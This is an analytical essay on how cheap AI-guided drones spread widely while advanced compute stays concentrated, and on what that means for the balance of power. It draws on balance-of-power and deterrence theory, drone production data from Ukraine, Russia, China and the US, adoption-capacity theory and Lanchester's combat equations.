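# The spread and the concentration of military AI, and the balance of power

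## The question and the theory it draws on

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of the work of fighting, such as finding a vehicle in a video image, steering a drone or proposing a plan of attack. Some of it now runs on cheap drones, which many states and some armed groups can buy or build, but the most capable AI models need chips and data centres that few countries have. Researchers and officials disagree about how this spread and concentration together affect the balance of power, meaning a distribution of military strength in which no state can dominate the others.

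If a large state with the best AI invades a small neighbour that has thousands of cheap drones, those drones will attack its trucks and soldiers every day of the campaign. But the invader can use its AI to find the drone crews, plan faster and direct its own drones. Ukraine's defence against Russia shows how large such a fight can become. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a US think tank, Ukraine uses about 10,000 small attack drones a day, and Russia probably uses a similar number. So the stronger side can have a large drone force too.

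The US defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) writes that affordable drones and AI are reducing the United States' advantage over its adversaries and letting smaller states and armed groups "punch above their weight". Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, uses the term "precise mass" for weapons that are both accurate and cheap enough to use in large numbers. In the interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), he says that essentially any country can now have them. Reports from the 2026 Iran war suggest the same. In *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, the journalist Fareed Zakaria cites 1,422 drones detected over the United Arab Emirates in eight days.

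Others accept that the weapons are spreading and fear the result. Global Security Review's *The New Economics of War* grants that cheap drones help smaller states deter larger neighbours, but points out that the same technology equips criminal networks and extremist groups. A third group doubts that drones do much to decide wars. Another Hoover Institution essay argues that wars still depend on manpower, industry and organisation, and that drone swarms cannot destroy deeply buried targets.

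The last camp focuses on the large state's AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that advanced AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals indefinitely. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI progress suddenly accelerates. On that view, the small state's drones would protect it only briefly.

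### Balance of power

"Balance of power" can refer to a distribution of strength, a policy or a theory. The historians Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, quote an old legal definition of the distribution as a "just equilibrium" that keeps any one nation from enforcing its will on the rest. They complain that the phrase mixes description with approval, and the word "just" in this definition supports their complaint. As a policy, it means acting to preserve such a distribution, as England did when it opposed whichever power threatened to dominate continental Europe. The theory holds that balances tend to form because states act this way, even if none of them values equilibrium for its own sake.

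The difference matters for claims about drones. In *The New Equalisers*, the British politician Tom Tugendhat writes that technology has altered the balance of power. This is a claim about the distribution of power. It doesn't address how other states will respond, which is the subject of balance-of-power theory.

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known form in 1979. It needs only two conditions: states live in anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them to protect them, and they want to survive. Each state must therefore look after itself. If one state grows much stronger than the rest, its neighbours cannot be sure that it will leave them alone, so they arm or join forces until it can no longer dominate. Older realists had traced war to a human lust for power. Neorealism, as Waltz presents it in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, rejects that lust as a sufficient cause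 and adds the effects of the system's structure.

States can balance in two ways. In *internal balancing*, a state builds up its own economy and forces, finds better strategies, or copies a rival's weapons. In *external balancing*, it finds allies. Cheap drones mainly affect internal balancing, since a country that could never match its neighbour's air force may still be able to afford a drone force. That could make it less dependent on allies, unless it has to import the drones' parts from one of them or from the neighbour.

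A threatened state can instead side with the power that threatens it, which political scientists call *bandwagoning*. It does so hoping to be left in peace or to share in the spoils. Weak states have more reason to bandwagon than strong ones, because they can rarely change who wins. A large lead in military AI could thus prompt other states to form a coalition against the leader or to rush to its side.

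Stephen Walt's *balance-of-threat* theory, from the 1980s, holds that states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. In his account, threat depends on a state's overall power, its nearness, its capacity to attack and how others read its intentions. Walt found that this explained the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan better than power alone. The theory implies that two countries with equal leads in AI could provoke very different reactions if one shared the technology with its neighbours and the other massed robots on a border.

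Historical evidence weighs against the strong version of Waltz's theory. In 2007 William Wohlforth and eight other scholars described eight international systems in which the other states failed to stop a conqueror, including those that Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin came to dominate. Conquest tended to succeed where the conqueror could govern what it took and no new powers arrived from outside. No coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War either, although by 2008 it was spending more on its forces than the rest of the world combined. If one state gains a lead in AI, others may therefore balance against it, but this is not guaranteed.

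Whether a balance keeps the peace is a separate question. Waltz notes that many historians blame the First World War on two closely matched coalitions, and the Second on the failure of some states to join together to correct an imbalance of power. According to power transition theory, a rival school, the danger of war is greatest when a challenger becomes about as powerful as the leading state.

### The security dilemma

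Even states that want only safety can frighten one another. A government buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot tell whether they are for defence or attack, so it buys more of its own, and the first government then feels less safe than before. This is called the *security dilemma*. It is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when the same weapon can be used for both. A drone that stops an invading column can also fly across the border and hit an airfield.

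AI makes military power harder to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead. A government that overrates its rival will arm too much, and one that overrates itself may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

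*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) recounts Scharre's argument that the present competition, which many writers call an arms race, is closer to an ordinary security dilemma. Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a countable weapon, and that military spending on it has not grown at the abnormal rates that mark real arms races. The distinction matters because states can sometimes calm a security dilemma by showing that their intentions are defensive. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* adds that arms races do not reliably cause wars, and treats any resulting rise in the chance of a great-power war as plausible, uncertain and possibly modest.

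### Deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening its failure or its cost. In its simplest form, it works when the attacker expects the attack to cost more than it gains. Suppose the attacker values victory at V and gives itself a probability p of winning. It expects the fighting to cost C. It also sees a probability q that the defender will retaliate and do harm R. If staying at peace is worth S to the attacker, deterrence holds when

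p × V − C − q × R < S.

Every quantity in this condition is the attacker's own estimate, so a strong defence does not deter an attacker who does not notice it or does not believe in it.

*Deterrence by denial* discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. This lowers p and usually raises C. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens harm in return, whether or not the attack succeeds, so it relies on q and R. Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100, p is 0.8, C is 30 and S is zero, with no threat of retaliation. The attacker expects to gain 80 − 30 = 50, and attacks. If the defender's drones cut p to 0.4 and raise C to 45, the expected result is 40 − 45 = −5, so denial deters the attack. If the defender has no such drones but the attacker sees a 30 per cent chance of retaliation that would do it 200 in harm, the expected result is 80 − 30 − 60 = −10, and the threat of punishment is enough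 to deter it.

Now suppose the attacker believes that its position will worsen if it waits, so that S is −20. Both −5 and −10 are better than −20, so it attacks in either case. Japan's leaders reasoned somewhat like this in 1941, when they went to war with a much stronger United States. More drones for the defender may not deter a government that thinks this way, and may even lead it to strike sooner.

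Glenn Snyder, who drew the distinction between denial and punishment in 1959, thought denial was the easier threat to believe. An attacker can see forces in the field, but it has to guess whether the defender intends to punish it. This reasoning only partly applies to drones, because an attacker can estimate how many a country has, but much of their value may lie in software that it cannot inspect before a war.

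Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of deterrence by punishment. A state has a *second-strike capability* if enough of its nuclear forces can survive a first attack and retaliate. When both sides have one, neither can escape retaliation by striking first, which is why Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. *Strategic stability* is a condition in which no side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. The US research institute RAND describes a related but more demanding condition, deterrence across several domains of war at once, which requires that an opponent have no incentive to start or escalate a conflict at any threshold, on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace.

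Speed could undermine that condition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and might tempt some to let AI take part in nuclear launch decisions. The temptation could be greatest for weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating the launch decision, is a precedent. The paper concedes, however, that delegating to AI could also make such decisions more rational.

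### Diffusion and concentration

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology and of the ability to use it. *Proliferation* is the spread of weapons to new holders when that spread is seen as a danger. The same shipment of drones can be called either, depending on what the speaker thinks of the buyer. Black (2026) uses *proliferation* in this sense in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, warning that AI could accelerate it, strengthen armed groups and increase instability.

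Concentration also has two senses. *Concentration between states* means that one state or bloc holds a lead in military AI that others cannot offset. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the former political scientist and filmmaker Charles Ferguson (2026) fears a rapid shift of power towards China and other innovative countries unless the United States and Europe change course. *Concentration within a state* means that fewer people are needed to use its armed force. In remarks quoted in Briefly's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race*, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, foresaw drones fighting with no human involved "except the few who control AI systems".

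Diffusion and concentration can rise together. If forty armies fly attack drones and nearly all the motors, batteries and chips come from one of their countries, that country can cut off the other thirty-nine in the middle of a war. Its hold over them grows with every drone they buy, even though a count of drones would show power spreading. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls drones cheap and decentralised, but still lists a reliable drone supply chain among three urgent military tasks. Software can follow the same pattern. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) predicts that autonomous hacking tools will both strengthen the dominant powers and help smaller states assert themselves, in which case the balance between them would depend on which side gains more.

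### What AI adds to a drone and to a headquarters

Pilots fly most small attack drones remotely, using video from the drone's camera. The weak point is the radio link, which jammers drown in noise, often just as the drone nears its target. Jammers also block the satellite signals that longer-range drones use to navigate.

AI helps with this in four ways:

- With *terminal guidance*, the operator marks a target and the software steers the last stretch, so that the drone can still hit if the link breaks.
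- For *navigation without GPS*, a drone can compare the ground below with stored images.
- *Target recognition* picks out vehicles or people in the video. A soldier told Vasyl Martyshchenko, reporting for Radio Liberty, that the AI sees a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see at all.
- *Coordination* lets drones divide up targets and routes among themselves. Only drones that do this form a *drone swarm*; a hundred drones launched together, each with its own pilot, do not.

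Military headquarters use AI to process information. Max Hunder of Reuters reports in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that Ukraine already uses AI to help plan operations and to analyse data on Russian missile attacks. Similar tools can compare drone video, intercepted signals and satellite images and propose targets. An army that does this faster can strike before the target moves. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officers who cannot keep up may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept".

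Levels of autonomy differ in what they leave to a person.

| Level | Who chooses the target | Who steers |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | The operator | The operator |
| Partly autonomous | The operator, sometimes from the software's suggestions | The operator for some of the flight, the software for the rest |
| Autonomous weapon | The software, once a person has activated it | The software |

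Most drones in use belong to the first two rows. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that when Ukraine struck Russian bombers at their bases in 2025, its drones used AI to find and hit their targets after losing signal. It also cited a finding by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. Use has since grown, and by January 2026 drones on both sides sometimes completed the final seconds of an attack on their own, according to a New York Times report summarised in Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). In September 2026 the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe judged in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible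 within a few years.

Some of the disagreement about whether autonomous weapons exist comes from how they are defined. Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* counts only single systems that navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot, and finds none. A looser definition, which requires only that the weapon pick its own target after launch, would include Israel's Harpy, a drone that has homed in on radar signals since the 1990s.

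The step from partial to full autonomy matters for the balance of power mostly because it removes the dependence on human pilots. As long as each drone needs a pilot, a state can use only as many at once as it has trained pilots, and those pilots can be killed or can refuse. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine's programme aims to reduce soldiers' direct involvement, though human oversight remains critical when a weapon engages. That oversight may not last long. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Joanna Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

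## Which parts of military AI spread and which stay scarce

An army that wants to fight with AI-guided drones needs airframes and components, onboard software, larger AI models for its headquarters, data to train them on, factories, and soldiers trained to use the technology. It also needs *compute*, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. A small country can buy some of these things within weeks, but even the Pentagon has struggled for years to acquire others.

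### Airframes, parts and factories

Simple drones spread fastest. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. Meduza's *Why Ukraine's defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026) puts the expected total for 2026 at about 7 million. Most are small, remotely piloted first-person-view (FPV) drones.

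Ukraine's drone production figures come from a government at war, and they conflict. In July 2026 Zelenskyy claimed that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Officials may sometimes be quoting what factories could make with enough funding, rather than what they do make. In June 2025 the defence minister, Rustem Umerov, put capacity at up to 10 million drones a year (Ukrinform, *Minister Umerov*), but output in 2025 was probably less than half of that. Units at the front still ran short. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, estimated that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500.

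Russia also makes millions of drones a year, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* by Jake Steckler (2026), a researcher and former US Army aviation officer. Its long-range force is growing too. Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered drones of the Iranian Shahed type in November 2026 alone (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). For China, Ferguson cites expected production of 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. That figure covers civilian makers, so it is a better guide to what Chinese factories could produce in a war than to what the Chinese army owns. Euromaidan Press, citing Bloomberg, reports that the United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year.

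Counts of finished drones don't show where the parts come from. Steckler reports that Chinese drones make up over 80 per cent of the world's commercial market and 90 per cent of the American one. The United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. China is also on course to control the market for "legacy" chips, the older, simpler chips that run a drone's flight control, radio and sensors.

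Umerov said in 2025 that Ukraine no longer depended on Chinese suppliers. A year later, Steckler found that it still partly depended on them. Even many of the drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Avoiding such parts is expensive. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States costs "literally 100 times" more, because US rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. This is one company's figure, but higher wages also make American production more expensive. A Ukrainian drone maker told him that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

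### Onboard software and the data behind it

Guidance software is cheap and easy to copy. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells an AI guidance module for $300 per drone. Such products need little computing power, according to *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026). Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with about a fourteenth of the computing power of the company's H200 data-centre chip. Russian drones also carry Jetson hardware, which Russia buys through grey-market dealers.

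Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese image dataset built to train a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Both cases support their argument that limits on the most powerful chips do little to stop armies from building AI weapons.

The AI that spreads this way is still fairly limited. The best object-detection models that fit on a small device perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler. Models that could reason about a scene, such as whether a tank is already wrecked, are too slow. A large aircraft can carry the computers and sensors for such work, but a disposable drone cannot. So armies still need pilots. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025, and soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot takes about three months to become even minimally effective.

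Data from real combat is harder to get than software. Ferguson thinks China is badly short of it because the country has not fought a war since 1979. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals with ties to the Chinese military. It finds that Chinese military researchers also complain repeatedly about scarce and poorly integrated data, especially in air combat and underwater. The Chinese researchers propose filling the gap with simulated data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that published articles may not reflect what the army does in practice.

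A country that has fought recently may still lack combat data. The US Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce, according to one of its AI officials, cited by Steckler. Ukraine has plenty of combat data and shares it selectively. One deal gives Britain battlefield data for developing AI drone swarms (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Combat data therefore tends to reach a country's friends first, and some of it probably becomes outdated quickly, since drone makers in Ukraine now change their products every few weeks.

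### AI models and compute

American companies make the most capable AI models, but Scharre puts Chinese models only a few months behind. He also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that in October 2025 the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models by three months.

Copying helps keep the gap small. In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs far less than reaching the same level independently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported that foreign competitors have done this on a large scale, violating the companies' terms of service. Scharre concludes that the practice cancels the American advantage in the most advanced AI capabilities.

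That conclusion is a little too strong, because distillation requires access to the stronger model. If a company holds a model back, or a government keeps a military version secret, outsiders can't train on its answers. Scharre himself thinks that restricting releases and cracking down on distillation could stretch a three-month lead to as much as 18 months, though he does not expect the lead to last. He also cites a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the best AI hacking abilities of April 2026 would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

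Scharre considers compute the exception to the rule that everything spreads. An army must pay for processor time whenever an analyst queries a model or the software searches an hour of drone video. If two armies have the same model but one has ten times as many chips, that army can search roughly ten times as much video in a day. Scharre compares compute to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age, and wants the Pentagon to count its AI chips as it counts ships and aircraft.

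Advanced chips are scarce because few firms can make them. Chip factories rely on equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. China cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, although it has made progress with an older type. Export controls on chips and equipment help keep advanced chips scarce.

Scharre's view of compute and Gupta and Reddie's can both be right, since compute matters far more in a headquarters than on a small drone. The Maven Smart System, which helps US officers choose targets, shows the difference large models can make. A US intelligence official quoted by Steckler said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. A state with good drones and few chips could still fall behind in processing targets, though Steckler notes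 that faster targeting did not bring the United States strategic success in Iran.

### Why some innovations spread slowly

Parts and prices explain only some of this pattern. Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory*, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), is a more general explanation. According to the theory, a state adopting a new way of fighting needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training and operations. An innovation spreads slowly if it costs a great deal per unit or requires deep organisational change.

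Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* describes the book's main cases. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation, so most navies gave up on them and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required little reorganisation, and they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing was cheap, but established organisations found it hard to adopt. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while the younger al-Qaeda did.

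Under this theory, high costs favour rich states, and the need for deep reorganisation favours newcomers, which have less to unlearn. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applied the theory to AI and added that technology with a civilian market spreads faster than purely military technology, and that software generally spreads faster than hardware.

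*Attack drones* are cheap and have a large civilian market. An army needs new units and many new pilots to use them, but it can add these without rebuilding its chain of command. They have spread rapidly, as the theory predicts. Even so, Steckler reports that Ukraine's leaders at first resisted FPV drones because they looked low-tech, and accepted them only when the alternative was losing more ground.

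Each drone in a *true swarm* may be cheap, but officers would have to give goals to hundreds of machines instead of orders to pilots, which Scharre expects to require more decentralised command. Part of the software also has no civilian equivalent because, as Horowitz pointed out in 2018, a swarm in battle must reorganise itself as the enemy shoots parts of it down.

This is a reason to discount some of the evidence for a Chinese lead. Ferguson writes that China leads the world in swarm-control software, citing displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones. But these displays follow a rehearsed programme, and nobody is jamming the drones or shooting at them. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of cooperating machines in Chinese military publications, with no sign of working applications. In Ukraine, the chief executive of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated"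 in January 2026. If the theory is right, swarms will spread slowly, and some of the first armies to use them well may be those without a powerful corps of fighter pilots to oppose their adoption.

In *AI-assisted command*, analysis tools should spread to any state that can pay for the compute, and battle-management software should spread more slowly. Software that sorts drone video fits into existing jobs, and Horowitz classed Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, as easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status profession. The Pentagon has since given three million people access to large language models, and Scharre reports that more than a million have used them. Software that helps run a battle requires much more change, including new specialists and new routes to promotion. Chinese military writers already worry that commanders do not know enough about AI to question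 its advice.

One weakness of the theory is that an organisation's capacity for change is hard to measure before it has tried to change, so an analyst can always explain a failure afterwards by saying that the capacity was missing. Horowitz admits that arguments about military culture run this risk. His claims about cost are easier to check in advance.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) stresses a different obstacle, the complexity of the weapon itself. It argues that catching up cheaply by copying the leader has become much harder, though many scholars assumed latecomers could do it. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to build fighter jets to rival those of the United States, despite modern communications and cyber espionage.

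*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) gives the example of a jet engine with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, which is too high for a fighter with only one engine. The same authors add in War on the Rocks that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. Engineers learn it through experience and never write it down, so spies cannot steal it.

A state that cannot copy a weapon may still be able to buy it. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the two authors say little about the arms trade. Sales and copying can also work together. Iran supplied Russia with thousands of drones, and Russia then built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs.

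Gilli and Gilli's argument from complexity also doesn't apply to cheap drones, because an army can tolerate losing a good share of them to faults. The American LUCAS attack drone is a copy of Iran's Shahed, so in this case the stronger country copied the weaker one. Steckler reports that its maker, SpektreWorks, may have had as few as fifteen employees when it won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and that the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The argument still applies well to advanced jets. It probably applies to swarms too, since many systems would have to work together while under attack.

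### How fast the strongest military adopts

Scharre concludes that the United States cannot keep cheap drones from its rivals, because the drones need no special technology. Nor can it keep AI from them for long, because commercial firms develop it and their work soon spreads abroad. He argues that advantage therefore depends on which military first learns to use the new tools well. Britain, he notes, pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States in using it. He also cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 had weapons less than three years apart on average.

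Ferguson accepts that the US military has adapted badly but rejects the idea of parity between large and small states. He thinks future power will depend on drone factories, AI infrastructure, training data and the political ability to use them, and that the first two strongly favour big countries. Scharre argues for parity but allows an exception that gives Ferguson some support. If a country's total compute determines its AI power, as Scharre writes, then a country with many more chips has an edge for as long as its rivals cannot obtain them. Scharre's argument is convincing for drones and published models, but it doesn't show that armies will be able to run equal amounts of AI.

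The Replicator programme tested how quickly the Pentagon could adopt cheap drones. In 2023 it set out to field several thousand expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler found that it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000.

Two officials who had worked on Replicator blamed its procedures. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. One office then managed the Switchblade's airframe while another managed its munition.

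Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI in the United States into eight kinds:

- *Technical problems:* small drones cannot carry the computers and sensors that reliable autonomy needs.
- *Culture:* the army spent over a decade pairing Shadow drones with Apache helicopters, always as the pilots' helpers. Some units left the drones behind when they deployed.
- *Bureaucracy:* procurement rules pile up over decades, and Replicator had to work through them.
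- *Politics:* Congress has repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring the Global Hawk drone to pay for a better one.
- *Industry:* parts are scarce and expensive, and makers of robot ships compete with AI data centres for the same engines.
- *Testing:* the navy's Fire Scout robot helicopter first flew a year after its contract, then waited six more years for clearance.
- *Integration:* units need new training, tactics and radio frequencies. In 2024 a US warship captain facing Houthi attacks put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.
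- *Oversight:* people must approve the use of force. Pilots in Afghanistan recalled waits of up to an hour.

He expects a war with an equal opponent to remove most of these obstacles, but not the shortage of parts and factories. He would keep some of them, including testing. The Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent in 2025, and he warns that soldiers will not trust weapons that nobody has properly tested. His evidence comes from interviews and cases in a single country, so it cannot show how much delay each obstacle causes or whether other peacetime armies do better. Ukraine has shortened its approval of new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, which suggests that the threat of defeat greatly reduces delays.

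Later American programmes are larger. The Pentagon has committed more than $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, and the army wants at least a million by 2028. The 2027 target is only about a twentieth of what Ukraine expects to make in 2026. A fibre-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and a British partner won the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition by more than ten points. The United States may therefore close part of the gap by buying from a smaller ally.

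### What a middle-sized state can field

Scharre writes that every military and armed group will soon have access to AI tools like those the United States used against Iran. This is already nearly true for models that anyone can download. The other layers determine whether a state can use these tools on a large scale and keep using them if its suppliers object.

In 2018, Horowitz was hopeful about rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, because AI could do work for which they lacked soldiers. He left open whether the necessary computing hardware would become affordable. Military AI would spread quickly if it did; otherwise, states would have to get it through trade, treaties or theft. Both have happened, depending on the size of the model. Small models for drones are within reach of almost any government, but running the largest models for a whole army is not.

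| Layer | What the state can do alone | What it must import | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframes and parts | Design and assemble small drones | Batteries, rare earths, simple chips | China |
| Onboard software | Write and adapt guidance software | Small AI computers such as the Jetson | The United States, though Russia still gets them |
| AI models | Run and adjust open-weight models | The newest closed models | American companies and their government |
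| Compute | Run a modest data centre | Advanced chips | The United States and its chip-making allies |
| Data | Record its own exercises and wars | Recent combat data, if it has been at peace | Ukraine or another country with experience |
| Factories | Set up workshops quickly | Capital, if its own budget is too small | Donors and investors |
| Trained units | Train pilots in a few months | Experienced instructors, at first | Nobody, once it has its own |

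Some of these suppliers could cut off a customer faster than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can end a customer's access within a day, but nobody can take back an open-weight model that an army has downloaded. An embargo on batteries takes effect only as stocks run down. At the rate Ukraine expects for 2026, about 19,000 drones a day, a reserve of a million battery packs would last less than two months.

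Ukraine is close to the best case for a middle-sized state, but Meduza reports that its drone makers lack capital. The government set aside a record 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, for Ukrainian-made drones in 2025, according to OSW. Ukraine also gets foreign money, including 1.2 billion euros that the European Union paid out in a single instalment in October 2026. Powers notes that 15.4 billion euros of EU defence support for 2026 was still unused that month, so part of the difficulty may be getting the money to the firms.

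Skilled workers are scarce in Ukraine too, because many have gone abroad or are at the front. Russian missiles hit factories, and property owners refuse to rent to arms makers for fear of becoming targets. Ukraine still imports its air defence systems, which drones have not replaced. A state at peace would not face missile strikes, but it would have less reason to hurry and probably fewer donors.

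Ukrainian firms are moving some of their work abroad. Ark Robotics, which makes ground robots, has opened its headquarters and a factory in Estonia. Swarmer, which writes software for autonomous drones, has moved its base to Texas, where American export law applies to its exports, including those to Ukraine.

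## How large numbers of cheap weapons offset better ones

A middle-sized state that builds thousands of drones usually still has worse aircraft, ships and missiles than a great power. Whether the drones can make up for that depends on how much numbers matter in battle relative to the quality of each weapon. Naval officers and engineers have written equations for this trade-off since the early twentieth century, and analysts now apply them to drones.

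### Precise mass

Before guided weapons, an air force needed large numbers of bombs to hit a target. In the Second World War, fewer than 20 per cent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets (Horowitz and Schwartz, *Stealth and Scale*, 2024). Late in the Cold War, the United States invested heavily in guided bombs and missiles. Each one was expensive but likely to hit, so the country could make do with smaller forces.

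Other states found this hard to copy because they needed satellites and reconnaissance aircraft to find targets, costly aircraft and submarines to carry the weapons, and people trained to use them together. Horowitz and Schwartz rated countries' capabilities in eight such technologies and found that the United States had kept a strong lead since at least the late 1980s. Their statistical analysis suggests that this lead discouraged some rivals from building the same kinds of weapons.

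Precise mass, Horowitz's term for combining accuracy with large numbers, has eroded that lead as guidance, satellite images and software have become cheap. An army that fights this way can afford to lose most of its weapons. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that Russia can sustain its attacks with Shahed drones even if only 10 or 20 per cent get through. At $30,000 to $50,000 per drone, each hit would cost $150,000 to $500,000. An American air-launched cruise missile can cost $2 million, though it carries a much larger warhead.

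Cheap weapons are unlikely to replace expensive ones. A submarine or a stealthy aircraft can survive among thousands of drones if the drones cannot find it. A military can also use both kinds together, sending drones to use up an enemy's air defences before a better missile destroys the main target.

### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which each side shoots at the other until one has nothing left. In the version that the mathematician MacKay (2005) sets out in *Lanchester combat models*, side A has A units, each of which destroys a enemy units per minute. Side B has B units, each of which destroys b. The losses are then

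dA/dt = −b × B and dB/dt = −a × A.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

a × A² − b × B² = constant.

If this quantity is positive, only B can run out of units, so A wins. Each side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units multiplied by the *square* of their number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

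Suppose 400 cheap drones of quality 1 fight 100 drones of quality 9. The cheap force has a strength of 1 × 400² = 160,000, and the better force has 9 × 100² = 90,000. The cheap force wins with a strength of 70,000 left over. The square root of 70,000 is about 265, so about 265 cheap drones survive and about 135 are lost, while all 100 of the better drones are destroyed. For a draw, each better drone would have to be 16 times as good as a cheap one.

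This result depends on all 400 drones fighting at once. If the better side can fight them in two groups of 200, one after the other, each group has a strength of 40,000. The better side beats the first group with a strength of 50,000 left, then beats the second with 10,000 left, or about 33 drones. MacKay uses a similar calculation to explain the old military advice against dividing one's forces.

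The law also assumes that every unit can see a target and aim at it. When artillery fires blindly into an area, a larger force in that area takes more hits, which offsets part of its advantage in numbers. Strength is then quality times the number of units, rather than the number squared. Under this *linear law*, the better drones in the example win, with a strength of 900 against 400.

MacKay shows that something similar can happen even with aimed fire. A few very good weapons facing many cheap ones always have a target, while most of the cheap ones cannot get into position to shoot back. With the same 400 cheap and 100 good drones, his equations for this case show that about 130 cheap drones are left when half the good ones are gone. If the battle then follows the square law, the 50 remaining good drones win, and about 25 survive.

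Battles of the past do not fit the square law well. Researchers have tried it on Kursk and the Ardennes, among others, and have also fitted looser equations in which the exponent on numbers can take any value. MacKay reports that the best-fitting values vary enormously from battle to battle. One analysis of a range of battles, by D. S. Hartley, implies an exponent of only 0.7. The choice of exponent decides how good a weapon must be to hold off four times as many:

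| How strength grows with numbers | Quality needed to match four times as many |
|---|---|
| Square law (exponent 2) | 16 times |
| Linear law (exponent 1) | 4 times |
| Hartley's fit to past battles (exponent 0.7) | 2.6 times |

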